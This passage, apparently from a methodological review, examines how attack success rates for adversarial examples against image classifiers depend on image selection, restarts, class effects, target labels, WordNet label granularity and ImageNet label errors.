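Zheng and colleagues found images on which every query-based attack either failed or needed very many queries. They plotted the decision regions of ResNet-50 around easy, medium and hard images. The hard images were far from any decision boundary, while the easy ones were close to a boundary or surrounded by small fragments of several classes. This is expected from the definition of the margin, and the evidence consists of pictures of selected examples. A large distance doesn't make an image safe. The researchers note that PGD, which uses the model's gradient, can succeed on an image where NES, which estimates the gradient from queries, fails.

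To find a predictor that needs no attack, Ozbulak and colleagues divided the model's second-highest class probability by its highest. If a model gives a picture 60% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", the ratio is 0.5. With 98% and 1%, it is about 0.01. In the June version, the ratio correlated at 0.52 with an image's transfer count and at about −0.6 with the perturbation needed. In the later version, a simpler measure, one minus the highest probability, did about as well.

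A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variance in transfer counts, so the ratio is a poor guide to any single image. It separates groups of images much better. These are the average results for PGD from ViT-L to AlexNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Images, by probability ratio | Transfer rate | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 1.7% | 9.76 |
| Lowest quarter | 4.7% | 9.58 |
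| All | 34.2% | 7.52 |
| Highest quarter | 75.1% | 6.73 |
| Highest tenth | 88.2% | 5.70 |

A tester could therefore report almost any success rate for the same attack and models by choosing images according to the models' confidence. A random sample prevents this because it includes high-confidence and low-confidence images in roughly the same proportions as the full test set.

Recent work tries to predict difficulty from the image alone. Raina and Gales had earlier trained a separate program to recognise attackable images, using a stand-in for the target model. *OTI* (2026) instead scores images by texture, which requires no model, and reports that the score separates easy from hard images across several attacks, tasks and datasets. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) links the weaknesses that classifiers share to an image's high-frequency content (fine detail and sharp edges). It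 proposes sharpening images in advance to make transfer attacks less effective. If that works, two test sets with the same subjects could give different ASRs because one is blurrier.

The texture score did not predict the attack's loss on a newer kind of model. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) tested the score on 200 images with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both pictures and text, and found a correlation of −0.05, with a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.09. That interval rules out a correlation near the 0.52 that Ozbulak and colleagues found for their ratio, although they counted transfers instead of measuring loss. Even among the small digit classifiers of Bosman and colleagues, the ranking of images by margin changed a lot from network to network, so a score computed without the model can only capture the difficulty that models share.

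### Filtering out the extremes

Ozbulak and colleagues suggest removing images with very low or very high probability ratios before sampling. They tested two filters, one that dropped the lowest and highest tenth of images and one that dropped the lowest and highest quarter. The range over 10,000 draws fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 with one filter and 7.6 with the other.

It is hard to see how filtering could have this effect, since the standard error depends only on the average rate and the number of images. With an average near 45%, the range should still be 11 to 12 points after either filter. For the range to fall to 7.6 points, the average would have to fall to about 12% or rise to about 88%, but it reportedly changed only slightly.

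Filtering also changes what is being estimated. When PGD attacks are transferred from ViT-L to AlexNet, removing the lowest and highest quarters of images lowers the average transfer rate from 34.2% to 30.1%. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same pair, the rate falls from 12.5% to 4.0%, because nearly all the successes were on images in the highest quarter. The filtered figure is the ASR for images on which the models are moderately confident, and an attacker who can choose the image will achieve a higher rate.

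Testers can get a more precise estimate by using the same ratio to divide the images into groups, then sampling each group in proportion to its size. In the PGD example, they would draw 250 images from the lowest quarter, 500 from the middle half and 250 from the highest quarter. This lowers the standard error from 1.50 points to about 1.28, the same gain as testing 1,380 images instead of 1,000. Sampling all 1,000 images from the middle half instead lowers it only to 1.45 and no longer estimates the rate for all the images.

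Filtering makes more sense for comparing two attacks. If both always succeed on the easiest images and always fail on the hardest, testing on those images won't reveal which attack is better, and the computing time is better used on the rest. The tester should report the difference between the attacks on the filtered set and measure the overall ASR on an unfiltered one.

### Restarts and seeds

The choice of images matters most when an attack succeeds on some and fails on others. The strongest white-box suites fail on few images when the classifier is undefended. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) did not use AutoAttack as its main test because that suite pushed nearly all models without robust training below 10% accuracy. The images matter more for transfer attacks, attacks with limited queries, and attacks on defended models, and the random choices inside the attack may matter more there too.

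Shirian and colleagues ran APGD-ℓ1, the ℓ1 version of a PGD variant from AutoAttack, five times on 700 ImageNet images. After each extra run, they kept the result with the highest loss for each image. The second run raised the ASR from 88.71% to 91.14%, and the next three raised it to 91.71%, 91.86% and 92.43%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the noise between seeds. The chance that the attack fails on image $i$ in the first run and succeeds in the second is $(1-p_i)p_i$, which is also the variance of a single attempt. The second run added 2.43 points, so the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is about 0.024. Dividing by 700 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.6 points between single runs on the same images. The standard error for new images of the same kind is about 1.2 points, so roughly a quarter of the variance comes from the seed and the rest from the images.

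Keeping the best of several runs raises the ASR every time, rather than just averaging out this noise. The gain of 3.7 points from five runs is about three standard errors, and testing more images with a single run would not recover it. Even five runs missed some adversarial examples. Shirian and colleagues also attacked the same images with an added limit of 64/255 on the change to each pixel value, and the attack succeeded on 18 images only with this limit. The perturbations it found were also allowed without the limit, so the true success rate without it is at least 95.0%, compared with the 92.43% they measured.

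On 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, increasing the number of restarts from one to five raised the ASR of APGD-ℓ1 from 95.58% to 98.08%. Running a suite of attacks instead of one gave a similar gain on another set of 1,000 images, where the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack reached 98.5%, compared with 96.2% for APGD-ℓ1 alone.

Restarts seem to change scores more than they change the ranking of models. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared standard vision transformers with ones that use a different attention mechanism. PGD with three random starts per image raised the ASR, but the latter were still more vulnerable. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) likewise found that using five starts instead of one lowered task success by 3 to 8 points, well below the largest gap between its policies.

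Repeats of the full standard AutoAttack with different attack seeds are hard to find. The closest figures come from *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), which used Sparse-AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that change only a few pixels. Robust accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points over three seeded runs, but the paper doesn't separate randomness in the attack from randomness in training. It also labels these numbers as variances in the table caption but as standard deviations in the text.

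Training can add far more variation than the attack does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained networks with ten different seeds and measured certified robustness, the share of inputs that a verifier can prove safe. The standard deviation between seeds was 28.8 points, and the best and worst networks were 83 points apart. Certified robustness differs from ASR, but a gap that large is a reason to be careful about judging a training method from one trained model, however many images the tester attacks.

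## Measurements class by class

Images of the same class tend to be similarly easy or hard to attack. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured this tendency on six datasets in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. For each dataset, they used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial versions of its training images. They then ran PGD on the test images and computed the robust accuracy of each class. For comparison, they trained ordinary classifiers and measured each class's accuracy on unaltered images. The table gives the gap between the best and worst class, in percentage points.

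| Dataset | Ordinary model, no attack | Adversarially trained model, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5.5 | 37.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 |
| STL-10 (ten classes, nearly the same as CIFAR-10's) | 36.1 | 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 |

For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gaps seem to cover only the 12 randomly chosen classes that Tian and colleagues plotted. Most of the ImageNet gap exists without any attack, because an ordinary classifier already recognises some classes far better than others. On CIFAR-10, the gap is five times as wide in the second column as in the first.

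The two columns differ in both training and attack, so we can't tell from the table which one widens the gap. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that training alone has a large effect. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the worst class was about 9 points below the average for an ordinary model and about 30 points below for an adversarially trained one.

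### Cats and automobiles

Tian and colleagues also attacked four larger CIFAR-10 models, each trained with a different version of adversarial training. The table below gives the PGD results for the model trained with the basic version, at a budget of about 8/255. It also gives the accuracies of an ordinary classifier on unaltered images, from *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026).

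| Class | Robust accuracy under PGD | Ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6% | 91.4% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 87.1% |
| Airplane | 63.8% | 76.5% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 85.5% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 79.0% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 80.4% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 70.1% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 70.5% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 76.1% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 62.5% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.87, even though the models come from papers five years apart. A tester who knows which classes a model tends to get wrong can therefore guess fairly well which classes an attack will succeed on most often.

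Another of the four models correctly labelled 710 of the 1,000 test images of cats before the attack and 262 after it, so its robust accuracy on cats was 26.2% and the ASR was about 63%.

Tian and colleagues ran five attacks on each of the four models. Automobiles had the highest robust accuracy and cats the lowest in all 20 combinations, but some of the results were very close. In one, cats scored 38.5% and birds 39.0%, a difference of one image, since that test used only 200 images per class. The 20 results also share test images, so an unusually difficult set of cats would have affected all of them.

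The choice of attack affects the size of the gap between classes more than their order. When Tian and colleagues replaced a single gradient step with PGD, robust accuracy on the basic model fell by 16 points for cats and 10 for automobiles. They then built a stronger version of PGD that rescales the model's outputs so that the gradient gives a clearer direction. Against one model, it lowered average robust accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4%. Automobiles lost 7.5 points and deer lost 24.9, so deer had looked about twice as robust under ordinary PGD as they were.

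### Real gaps and doubtful ranks

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, and ImageNet's validation set has 50. If the true attack success rate is 50%, the standard error for one class is 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.1 on ImageNet. Even if several classes had the same true rate, their highest and lowest measured rates would differ by chance.

| Classes compared | Images per class | Expected gap if all classes are equal | Measured gap |
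|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 4.9 points | 46.3 points |
| 12 (ImageNet) | 50 | 23 points | 78 points |
| 1,000 (ImageNet) | 50 | 46 points | – |

Chance can't explain either of the measured gaps. But the last row shows that a 46-point gap between the best and worst of all 1,000 ImageNet classes would be no evidence that the classes differ. With 50 images per class, the worst of 1,000 equal classes would on average score about 23 points too low, so a worst-class figure for ImageNet needs many more images per class.

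A class ranking can be broadly right even if it puts closely matched classes in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, cats are 11 points below the next class, a gap of more than five standard errors. Deer, dogs and birds are within 2.4 points of each other, and the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 2.2 points, so their order could easily change with new images.

On ImageNet this uncertainty affects most of the list. Suppose the true rates of two classes are 50% and 55%. With 50 images each, the class with the lower true rate ranks higher about 31% of the time, compared with about 1% with 1,000 images each. Tian and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points across ImageNet classes. If the 1,000 true rates follow a bell curve with that spread, a class that scores 50% and ranks 500th could have a true rank anywhere from about 300th to 700th.

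Agreement between models doesn't remove this problem. Benz and colleagues compared the class results of five adversarially trained ImageNet models on unaltered images and found similarities above 0.92, where 1 means identical patterns. They conclude that class differences come from the dataset, not the architecture. That is plausible, but every model was tested on the same 50 images of each class. If those 50 happen to be difficult, the class will look weak on all five models but may look average in a new sample.

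### Close neighbours

An image's margin depends on the nearest wrong class. Write $d_c(x)$ for the smallest change that makes the model label image $x$ as class $c$. The margin is then

$$\text{margin}(x) = \min_{c \neq y} d_c(x)$$

where $y$ is the correct label. One close neighbour is enough to make the margin small, however far away all the other classes are. For an attack with target $t$, only $d_t(x)$ matters.

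The wrong labels given to cats fit this explanation. Of the 738 test cats that the model misclassified under attack, it labelled 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs and only 16 as automobiles. Other animals made up 87% of the wrong labels but only five of the nine possible wrong classes. Benz and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of related things. Most errors stayed within a group, and images from the "people" group were almost never labelled as "reptiles".

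Tian and colleagues tested the explanation by deleting all dogs, the neighbouring class, from the training set and retraining the model. They then attacked 200 cat images that the original model had labelled as dogs under attack, and the new model labelled 119 of them as cats. Retraining alone changes some results, so a second model retrained with dogs included would be needed to tell how many of the 119 are due to removing dogs. In another experiment, they trained the model to protect dogs less. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs, as one would expect if the boundary between the two classes had moved.

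Resemblance between the animals is one cause, and the backgrounds of the photos are another. When Tian and colleagues put a white background behind all 1,000 test cats, robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while accuracy without an attack rose by only 3 points. A class's attack success rate therefore depends partly on where its photos were taken, and a new set of cat photos taken indoors might give a different rate.

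### Raising the worst class

Benz and colleagues tried to even out accuracy across classes during training. After each pass through the data, they gave more weight to classes with below-average accuracy and less to the others. Under attack, the worst class went from more than 30 points below the average to about 15 points below. But cats gained only about 7 points, while average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so roughly half of the narrowing came from the other classes getting worse.

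Later methods have smaller drawbacks. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) compares several on CIFAR-10, using the same small network, ResNet-18, and the same attack, AutoAttack. The paper's method, ABSLD, builds on RSLAD, in which a small network learns to copy the output probabilities of a larger robust one. ABSLD concentrates those probabilities more on a single class for images from the classes that the small network performs worse on.

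| Training method | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 46.4% | 16.8% |
| TRADES | 48.2% | 25.9% |
| WAT (aims to raise the worst class) | 46.0% | 29.5% |
| DAFA (aims to reduce class gaps) | 48.1% | 29.0% |
| RSLAD | 51.3% | 25.5% |
| ABSLD (aims to reduce class gaps) | 50.3% | 31.0% |

ABSLD scores 5.5 points higher than RSLAD on the worst class and 1.0 point lower on average. The standard error of the worst-class difference is about 2 points if we treat the two tests as independent, so the gain is probably real for these two networks. The half-point difference between WAT and DAFA is too small to be meaningful. In the first two rows, the averages differ by 1.7 points and the worst classes by 9.1, so an average can reveal little about the worst class.

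Worst-class accuracy fluctuates a lot during training, so the 2025 comparison keeps, for each method, the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class accuracy. If it used the test images to choose checkpoints, its worst-class figures will be somewhat too high. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the weakest tenth of classes remains close to zero with every method, at 3.7% for RSLAD and 5.6% for ABSLD.

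Another method, in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), improved accuracy under PGD on cats and deer but slightly reduced it on some of the strongest classes. This trade-off may not be necessary when there is no attack. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* reports that its method raised accuracy on unaltered cat images by 9.1 points without lowering accuracy on any other class.

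### Newer models

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored each class without running an attack, for 17 defended CIFAR-10 models, many of them from 2019 to 2021. The score is based on a lower bound on the margin, calculated from the gap between the model's confidence in the correct class and in the runner-up. Cats had the lowest score in 13 models and dogs in the other four. In those four, dogs scored at most 0.015 below cats, which is less than the noise allowance of 0.069 that Shah and colleagues calculate for 1,000 images per class. That allowance is a cautious upper limit, so some of these differences may be real.

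Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models have larger gaps between classes. This is partly because a model with scores near 0.1 has little room for a large gap. They also give a relative measure of inequality, which is 0 when all classes score the same. It is mostly lower for more robust models, falling from 0.33 for a model with an average score of 0.13 to 0.11 for the model with the highest average, 0.53.

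Results for the strongest ImageNet models are rarely reported by class. RobustBench, the public leaderboard of defended models, lists one clean accuracy and one accuracy under AutoAttack for each model, according to Bunzel. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoAttack results for four strong models, from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 to 62.3% for Swin-L, a large vision transformer. These results come from 1,000 images drawn at random from the validation set. A sample like that has no images from about 360 of the 1,000 classes, so it can't be used to calculate class rates.

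### The class aimed at

In a targeted attack, the label the attacker wants matters as well as the label the image has. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, compared the easiest and hardest targets they could pick by meaning alone. For each ImageNet class, they used a language model or a dictionary-like database to find the label with the most similar meaning and the one with the least similar meaning. They then ran five attacks on three classifiers with both targets. These are the targeted success rates when CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, chose the labels:

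| Attack | EfficientNetV2-B0, most / least similar | MobileNetV2, most / least similar | ResNet50V2, most / least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 27% / 1% | 19% / 0% | 12% / 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 28% / 1% | 47% / 9% | 26% / 1% |
| SPSA (estimates the gradient from outputs) | 20% / 0% | 36% / 1% | 23% / 0% |
| PGD with momentum | 99% / 97% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 80% |
| PGD | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |

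The choice of target greatly affects the success rates of the three weaker attacks but hardly affects PGD's. PGD's near-100% rate shows only that it could reach nearly all targets within its budget. Some targets may still be closer than others, and a smaller budget might bring the difference back. The single gradient step changed the label of about 90% of images whichever target it aimed at, but seldom to the one the attacker wanted.

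If a tester picks a new target at random for each image, the ASR averages over easy and hard targets. Most of the 999 wrong ImageNet labels have little to do with any given image, so random targets probably behave more like the least similar labels than the most similar ones. A weak attack can therefore have an ASR near zero for random targets but 20% or more when the attacker accepts a similar label. Whether reaching a similar label should count as a success is a separate question.

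Other testers pick one target for the whole test, so the result depends heavily on that choice. The CLIP-based attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* computes a single perturbation for each target and adds it to every image. For ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ASR was 95.3% with "bicycle" as the target and 14.6% with "road". On ImageNet, the ASR averaged over seven types of classifier was 69.7% for "hen", between 64% and 69% for three other targets, and 23.0% for "Labrador retriever".

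ImageNet has many other dog breeds, which may be why it is hard to make the model predict exactly "Labrador". The label was among the model's top five predictions 63.4% of the time, so many of the failures were close. The study itself suggests that some classes depend on features, such as colour, that a small perturbation can't easily reproduce.

The study's main results target class 8 in every dataset, which is "bicycle" in CIFAR-100 and "hen" in ImageNet. Using the same number throughout is a neutral rule, but both classes turned out to be the easiest of the five targets tested. On CIFAR-100, the attack success rate is 93.6% for "bicycle" and averages 77.7% over all five targets. On ImageNet, it is 69.7% for "hen" and averages 58.6% over all five.

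Testing more images can't correct for an unusual target, because all attempts at one target form a cluster. The five CIFAR-100 rates for ResNet have a standard deviation of about 32 points. A tester who chose one target at random and tried it on unlimited images would therefore still estimate the average rate across all targets with a standard error of about 32 points. With five targets, the standard error would be about 14 points. Five rates give only a rough idea of the spread. Each rate also comes from a single perturbation, so some of the difference between "bicycle" and "road" may be luck in the optimisation.

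## Fine-grained labels and what counts as a mistake

More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Only 27 are for insects, which have about a million known species. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) points out that just one of the 27, the monarch butterfly, is a single species. The others are broad kinds such as "ant" and "dragonfly".

Some labels are finer-grained than others, and this affects the attack success rate. A perturbation that makes a classifier mistake one breed of terrier for another counts as a success, but an equally small perturbation that makes one species of ant look like another does not, because both species have the label "ant".

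### Where the labels come from

ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database of English words. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into sets called synsets, arranged from general to specific, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*. Each ImageNet class is one noun synset. The path up from "toy poodle" leads through "dog" and "canine" to "mammal", "vertebrate" and "organism". Of ImageNet's classes, 130 are canines, 218 are mammals, 337 are vertebrates and 410 are organisms. Another 522 are artefacts, from clothing to vehicles.

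The designers of ImageNet's 1,000-class list meant to avoid any class that contains another, but they didn't fully succeed. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 11.9% of the wild-animal classes overlap with others. For example, a meerkat is a kind of mongoose, and each has its own class. Kisel and colleagues found 151 problem classes of all kinds, including near-synonyms, parts of other objects, and things that usually appear together.

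"Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, though people now use the words interchangeably. Without any attack, OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, labelled 45% of the training images in the "laptop" class as notebooks and 36% as laptops. An attack that changes "laptop" to "notebook" raises the ASR even though the meaning of the answer hasn't changed.

### Mistakes that stay in the group

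In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong labels attacked images receive, using the adversarial examples from their experiment on source images. In that experiment, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack produced 289,244 transfers between seven models. In 71.1% of these transfers, the wrong label was already among the target model's top five guesses for the unaltered image. The correct label holds first place, which leaves four places for wrong labels, and a wrong label picked at random would be in one of them 0.4% of the time.

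They also used the WordNet hierarchy to check how often a mistake stayed within a group of related classes. The table gives their results for five groups. Their counts can be used to estimate two transfer rates for each group, since every image had 84 chances to transfer (two attacks on each of 42 pairs of models).

| Group | Classes | Mistakes that stay in the group | Expected with random wrong labels | Transfer rate, any wrong class | Transfer rate, class outside the group |
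|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 25.4% | 3.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 12.6% | 5.2% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 14.5% | 7.1% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 15.3% | 15.1% |

Canines are the easiest of the five groups to attack if any wrong class counts as a mistake, but canines and birds are the hardest if only classes outside the group count. Merging the 130 canine classes into one would remove 45,089 successes, or 16% of all the transfers in the experiment, without any change to the images, models or attacks.

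In contrast, nearly all mistakes on mechanisms, a small group of devices in WordNet, are classes outside that group. Yet 63.8% are still among the model's original top five predictions. Classes can therefore be similar to a model but far apart in WordNet.

Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many untargeted successes are plausible misclassifications. The wrong labels are plausible, but all seven models had labelled these images correctly before the attack, so the perturbation caused the mistakes. The procedure probably also favours plausible mistakes, because the attack ran only until an image fooled the target model, and the first wrong label that an image reaches is likely to be close to the right one.

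### Attacks that must leave the group

Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define a hierarchical adversarial example as one that causes a mistake between coarse classes. Let image $x$ have the fine label $y$, which belongs to the coarse class $z$. The altered image $x'$ must meet four conditions:

1. The model labels the original image $x$ correctly as $y$.
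2. The change from $x$ to $x'$ stays within the perturbation budget.
3. The model gives $x'$ a wrong label $y'$.
4. The label $y'$ does not belong to $z$.

The first three conditions define an ordinary adversarial example. The fourth makes the attacker's task harder, because the nearest wrong class may belong to $z$. With $d_c(x)$ again for the smallest change that makes the model label $x$ as class $c$,

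$$\min_{c \notin z} d_c(x) \;\ge\; \min_{c \neq y} d_c(x)$$

The right side is the ordinary margin, and the left side is the margin for leaving the coarse class.

An untargeted attack has no reason to look for the larger change. If it turns a pine into an oak, we don't know whether it could also have turned the pine into a truck. Ma and colleagues therefore wrote an attack that runs PGD towards every fine label outside the coarse class in turn and stops at the first success. Each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups has five labels, so the attack has up to 95 targets per image. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100 with 20 rounds of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

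| Training method | Fine labels, untargeted attack | Coarse labels, same attack | Coarse labels, attack aimed outside the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 21.4% | 37.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training, with targets in other coarse classes | 17.2% | 41.3% | 22.1% |
| TRADES | 26.7% | 41.5% | 30.0% |

With ordinary training, the model still gets the coarse class right for a quarter of the images under the untargeted attack, but only because that attack isn't designed to change the coarse class. With adversarial training, scoring by coarse labels adds 16 points of accuracy under the untargeted attack, but only 3 points when the attack aims for a label outside the coarse class. The last column is based on 1,000 images, and its standard error of about 1.4 points is too small to explain the drop.

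Rescoring an old untargeted result by coarse label therefore gives only a lower bound on the coarse-label ASR. The 3.9% for canines is also a lower bound, because those attacks were not designed to move the predicted label outside the canine group.

The weaker test can also make the wrong model look better. Under the untargeted attack, training with targets in other coarse classes gives coarse accuracy 3.5 points higher than basic adversarial training. Under the aimed attack, it gives coarse accuracy 2.5 points lower. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the apparent advantage has at least disappeared.

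Ma and colleagues also built a defence around the hierarchy. One network estimates the probability of each coarse class, and a separate network for each coarse class estimates the probabilities of its fine labels. Multiplying the two gives the probability of each fine label. With adversarial training, the defence kept 24.4% accuracy against their strongest aimed attack, compared with 24.0% for a single network. The improvement, which they call significant, amounts to four images in 1,000.

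### The same images at three levels

Suppose a model correctly identifies the breed in 100 photographs of dogs, and an attacker then perturbs them. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Label after the attack | Images | Success by breed? | Success by "dog"? | Success by "animal"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct breed | 40 | no | no | no |
| Another breed of dog | 45 | yes | no | no |
| Another animal | 9 | yes | yes | no |
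| An object | 6 | yes | yes | yes |
| **ASR** | 100 | **60%** | **15%** | **6%** |

The standard errors are 4.9, 3.6 and 2.4 points. They shrink more slowly than the rates, so relative to its size, the 6% is much less certain than the 60%.

The label level can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. A second attack might leave 60 of the labels correct and change the other 40 from dogs to objects. It would score 40% at every level, which is lower than the first attack's score when counting by breed but much higher when counting by "dog" or "animal".

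Coarser labels also change the clean-correct set. Suppose the tester started with 130 photographs, and before any attack the model named the wrong breed for 28 and something other than a dog for two. Scoring by breed excludes all 30, but scoring by "dog" excludes only the two, because the model recognised a dog in the other 28. If the attack makes the model label seven of those 28 as something other than a dog, the ASR is (15 + 7)/128, or 17%, instead of 15%.

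### Ways to grade a mistake

Coarse-label ASR is the simplest alternative to the usual score. It treats mistakes within a group as harmless and all mistakes between groups as equally bad. The result can also depend heavily on the choice of groups, as in the invented example.

A graded score measures how far the wrong label is from the correct one in the hierarchy, which avoids a single cutoff. One version counts the levels from the correct label up to the first category that also includes the wrong label. In the invented example, another breed scores 1, another animal 2 and an object 3. The first attack averages (45 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 6 × 3)/100 = 0.81 and the second averages 1.2.

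This score counts every level as an equally big step, but the levels in WordNet probably aren't equal. By this measure, mistaking a fruit for a vegetable would be worse than mistaking a dog for a snake. In the groups that Ozbulak and colleagues list, a dog breed is three levels below "vertebrate", the first group that also includes snakes. An edible fruit is five levels below the top of the hierarchy, which is the only group it shares with vegetables.

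Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022), in *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank*, grade mistakes by the model's own ranking of the labels. They adapt two measures that search engines use to judge a list of results and apply them to the classifier's list of labels. In one of their examples, one attack makes a model label a green snake as a green mamba, its second choice for the unaltered picture, and another makes it label the snake as a baseball, its 117th choice. Plain reciprocal rank would give these labels 1/2 and 1/117, where a smaller value means a larger change. Their measures also account for the probabilities behind the ranks.

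Judging mistakes by the model's ranking of labels takes the picture into account. The model may rank plant labels higher for a poodle in front of flowers than for a poodle on a sofa, while a fixed distance between words is the same for both. But this approach assumes that a highly ranked label is a mild mistake. For one photograph of a toy poodle, the model's top four labels were dogs and the fifth was "seat belt", so calling the poodle a seat belt would count as a fairly small error. Rankings also differ between models, which makes their scores hard to compare.

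Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, choose the level before the attack starts. Their method, InSUR, doesn't alter an existing photograph. It gives a description to an image generator and steers the generator towards a picture that fits the description but fools a classifier. They argue that turning a great white shark into a tiger shark is too easy to show that an attack would work in a real setting, so they pick a broader label for each class from WordNet:

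1. Remove the labels that are too general by hand.
2. On each path through the hierarchy, take the lowest remaining general label as a candidate.
3. Drop every candidate that lies beneath another candidate.

For a canoe, the broader label is "boat", and the attack counts as a success only if the classifier's answer is not a kind of boat. The table gives ASRs for transfer attacks computed on ResNet-50, averaged over several target models. In the last two columns, the attacker applied random transformations to the image while computing the attack, which often helps the attack transfer.

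| Attack | Fine labels | Coarse labels | Fine labels, with transformations | Coarse labels, with transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.5% | 22.8% | 58.8% | 63.7% |
| SD-NAE | 47.4% | 31.8% | 61.7% | 26.3% |
| VENOM | 34.4% | 34.9% | 31.4% | 28.1% |
| InSUR | 62.0% | 47.9% | 75.8% | 57.4% |

Hu and colleagues generated separate images for each task, so the coarse rate can exceed the fine one. The ranking of the attacks also changes between fine and coarse labels. With transformations, InSUR's success rate is 17 points higher than MI-FGSM's on fine labels and 6 points lower on coarse ones, although MI-FGSM's images look much less natural.

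Choosing the WordNet level in advance lets a tester aim the attack at the category boundary that matters. It also prevents the tester from trying several levels and reporting the most flattering result. But it assumes that WordNet has a category at the right level, and choosing that level still requires judgement.

### When similar classes matter most

How serious a mistake is depends on what the classifier is used for. Ma and colleagues motivate their definition with the view, which many people would share, that mistaking a pine for an oak is less serious than mistaking a fish for a truck. For some uses, however, confusing two similar classes is the more serious mistake. ImageNet has separate classes for the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, and the polecat, a close relative. If a wildlife survey uses a classifier to count black-footed ferrets, an attack that gets them labeled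 as polecats ruins the count. The same attack would have an ASR of zero if the labels were scored by "animal", or even by "weasel family".

The same objection applies to medical images, industrial inspection and product recognition. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* that this work depends on telling similar things apart. A taxonomy may also group labels that need opposite responses. For example, it may group two speed-limit signs because they are nearly the same kind of object, but a car that reads 30 as 80 is dangerous.

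Coarse scoring makes more sense when everything in a group calls for the same response. Brama and colleagues give the example of a security system that looks for weapons. If an attacker disguises a weapon as an animal and a defence makes the system detect a weapon again, it hardly matters whether the system names the right kind of weapon. A tester can define groups for one application instead of taking them from WordNet, an approach Ma and colleagues also consider valid. The resulting ASR measures harm in that application and may mean little in another.

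### Wrong labels in the test set

All these scores depend on the original label being correct. Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 experts to check the 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes. The experts found that 12.3% of the images did not show the animal on the label. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. In 16 classes, at least half the images were mislabeled. The rate was 98% for the black-footed ferret, 96% for both the rock crab and the tailed frog, and 92% for the kit fox.

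Part of the cause is how ImageNet's makers collected the labels. They searched the web for each class name and asked crowd workers whether each picture showed the object. The workers saw a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, but no similar classes to choose from. This method works for a tiger but is less reliable for a polecat, which few people can tell from a mink.

Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to relabel four classes from the weasel family in the validation set. The original labels were correct for 68% of "mink" images, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat" and 2% of "black-footed ferret", which is one image out of 50. Another 30% of the "mink" images were too unclear to identify. Of the "black-footed ferret" images, 80% show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own in ImageNet, so no available label is fully correct for them.

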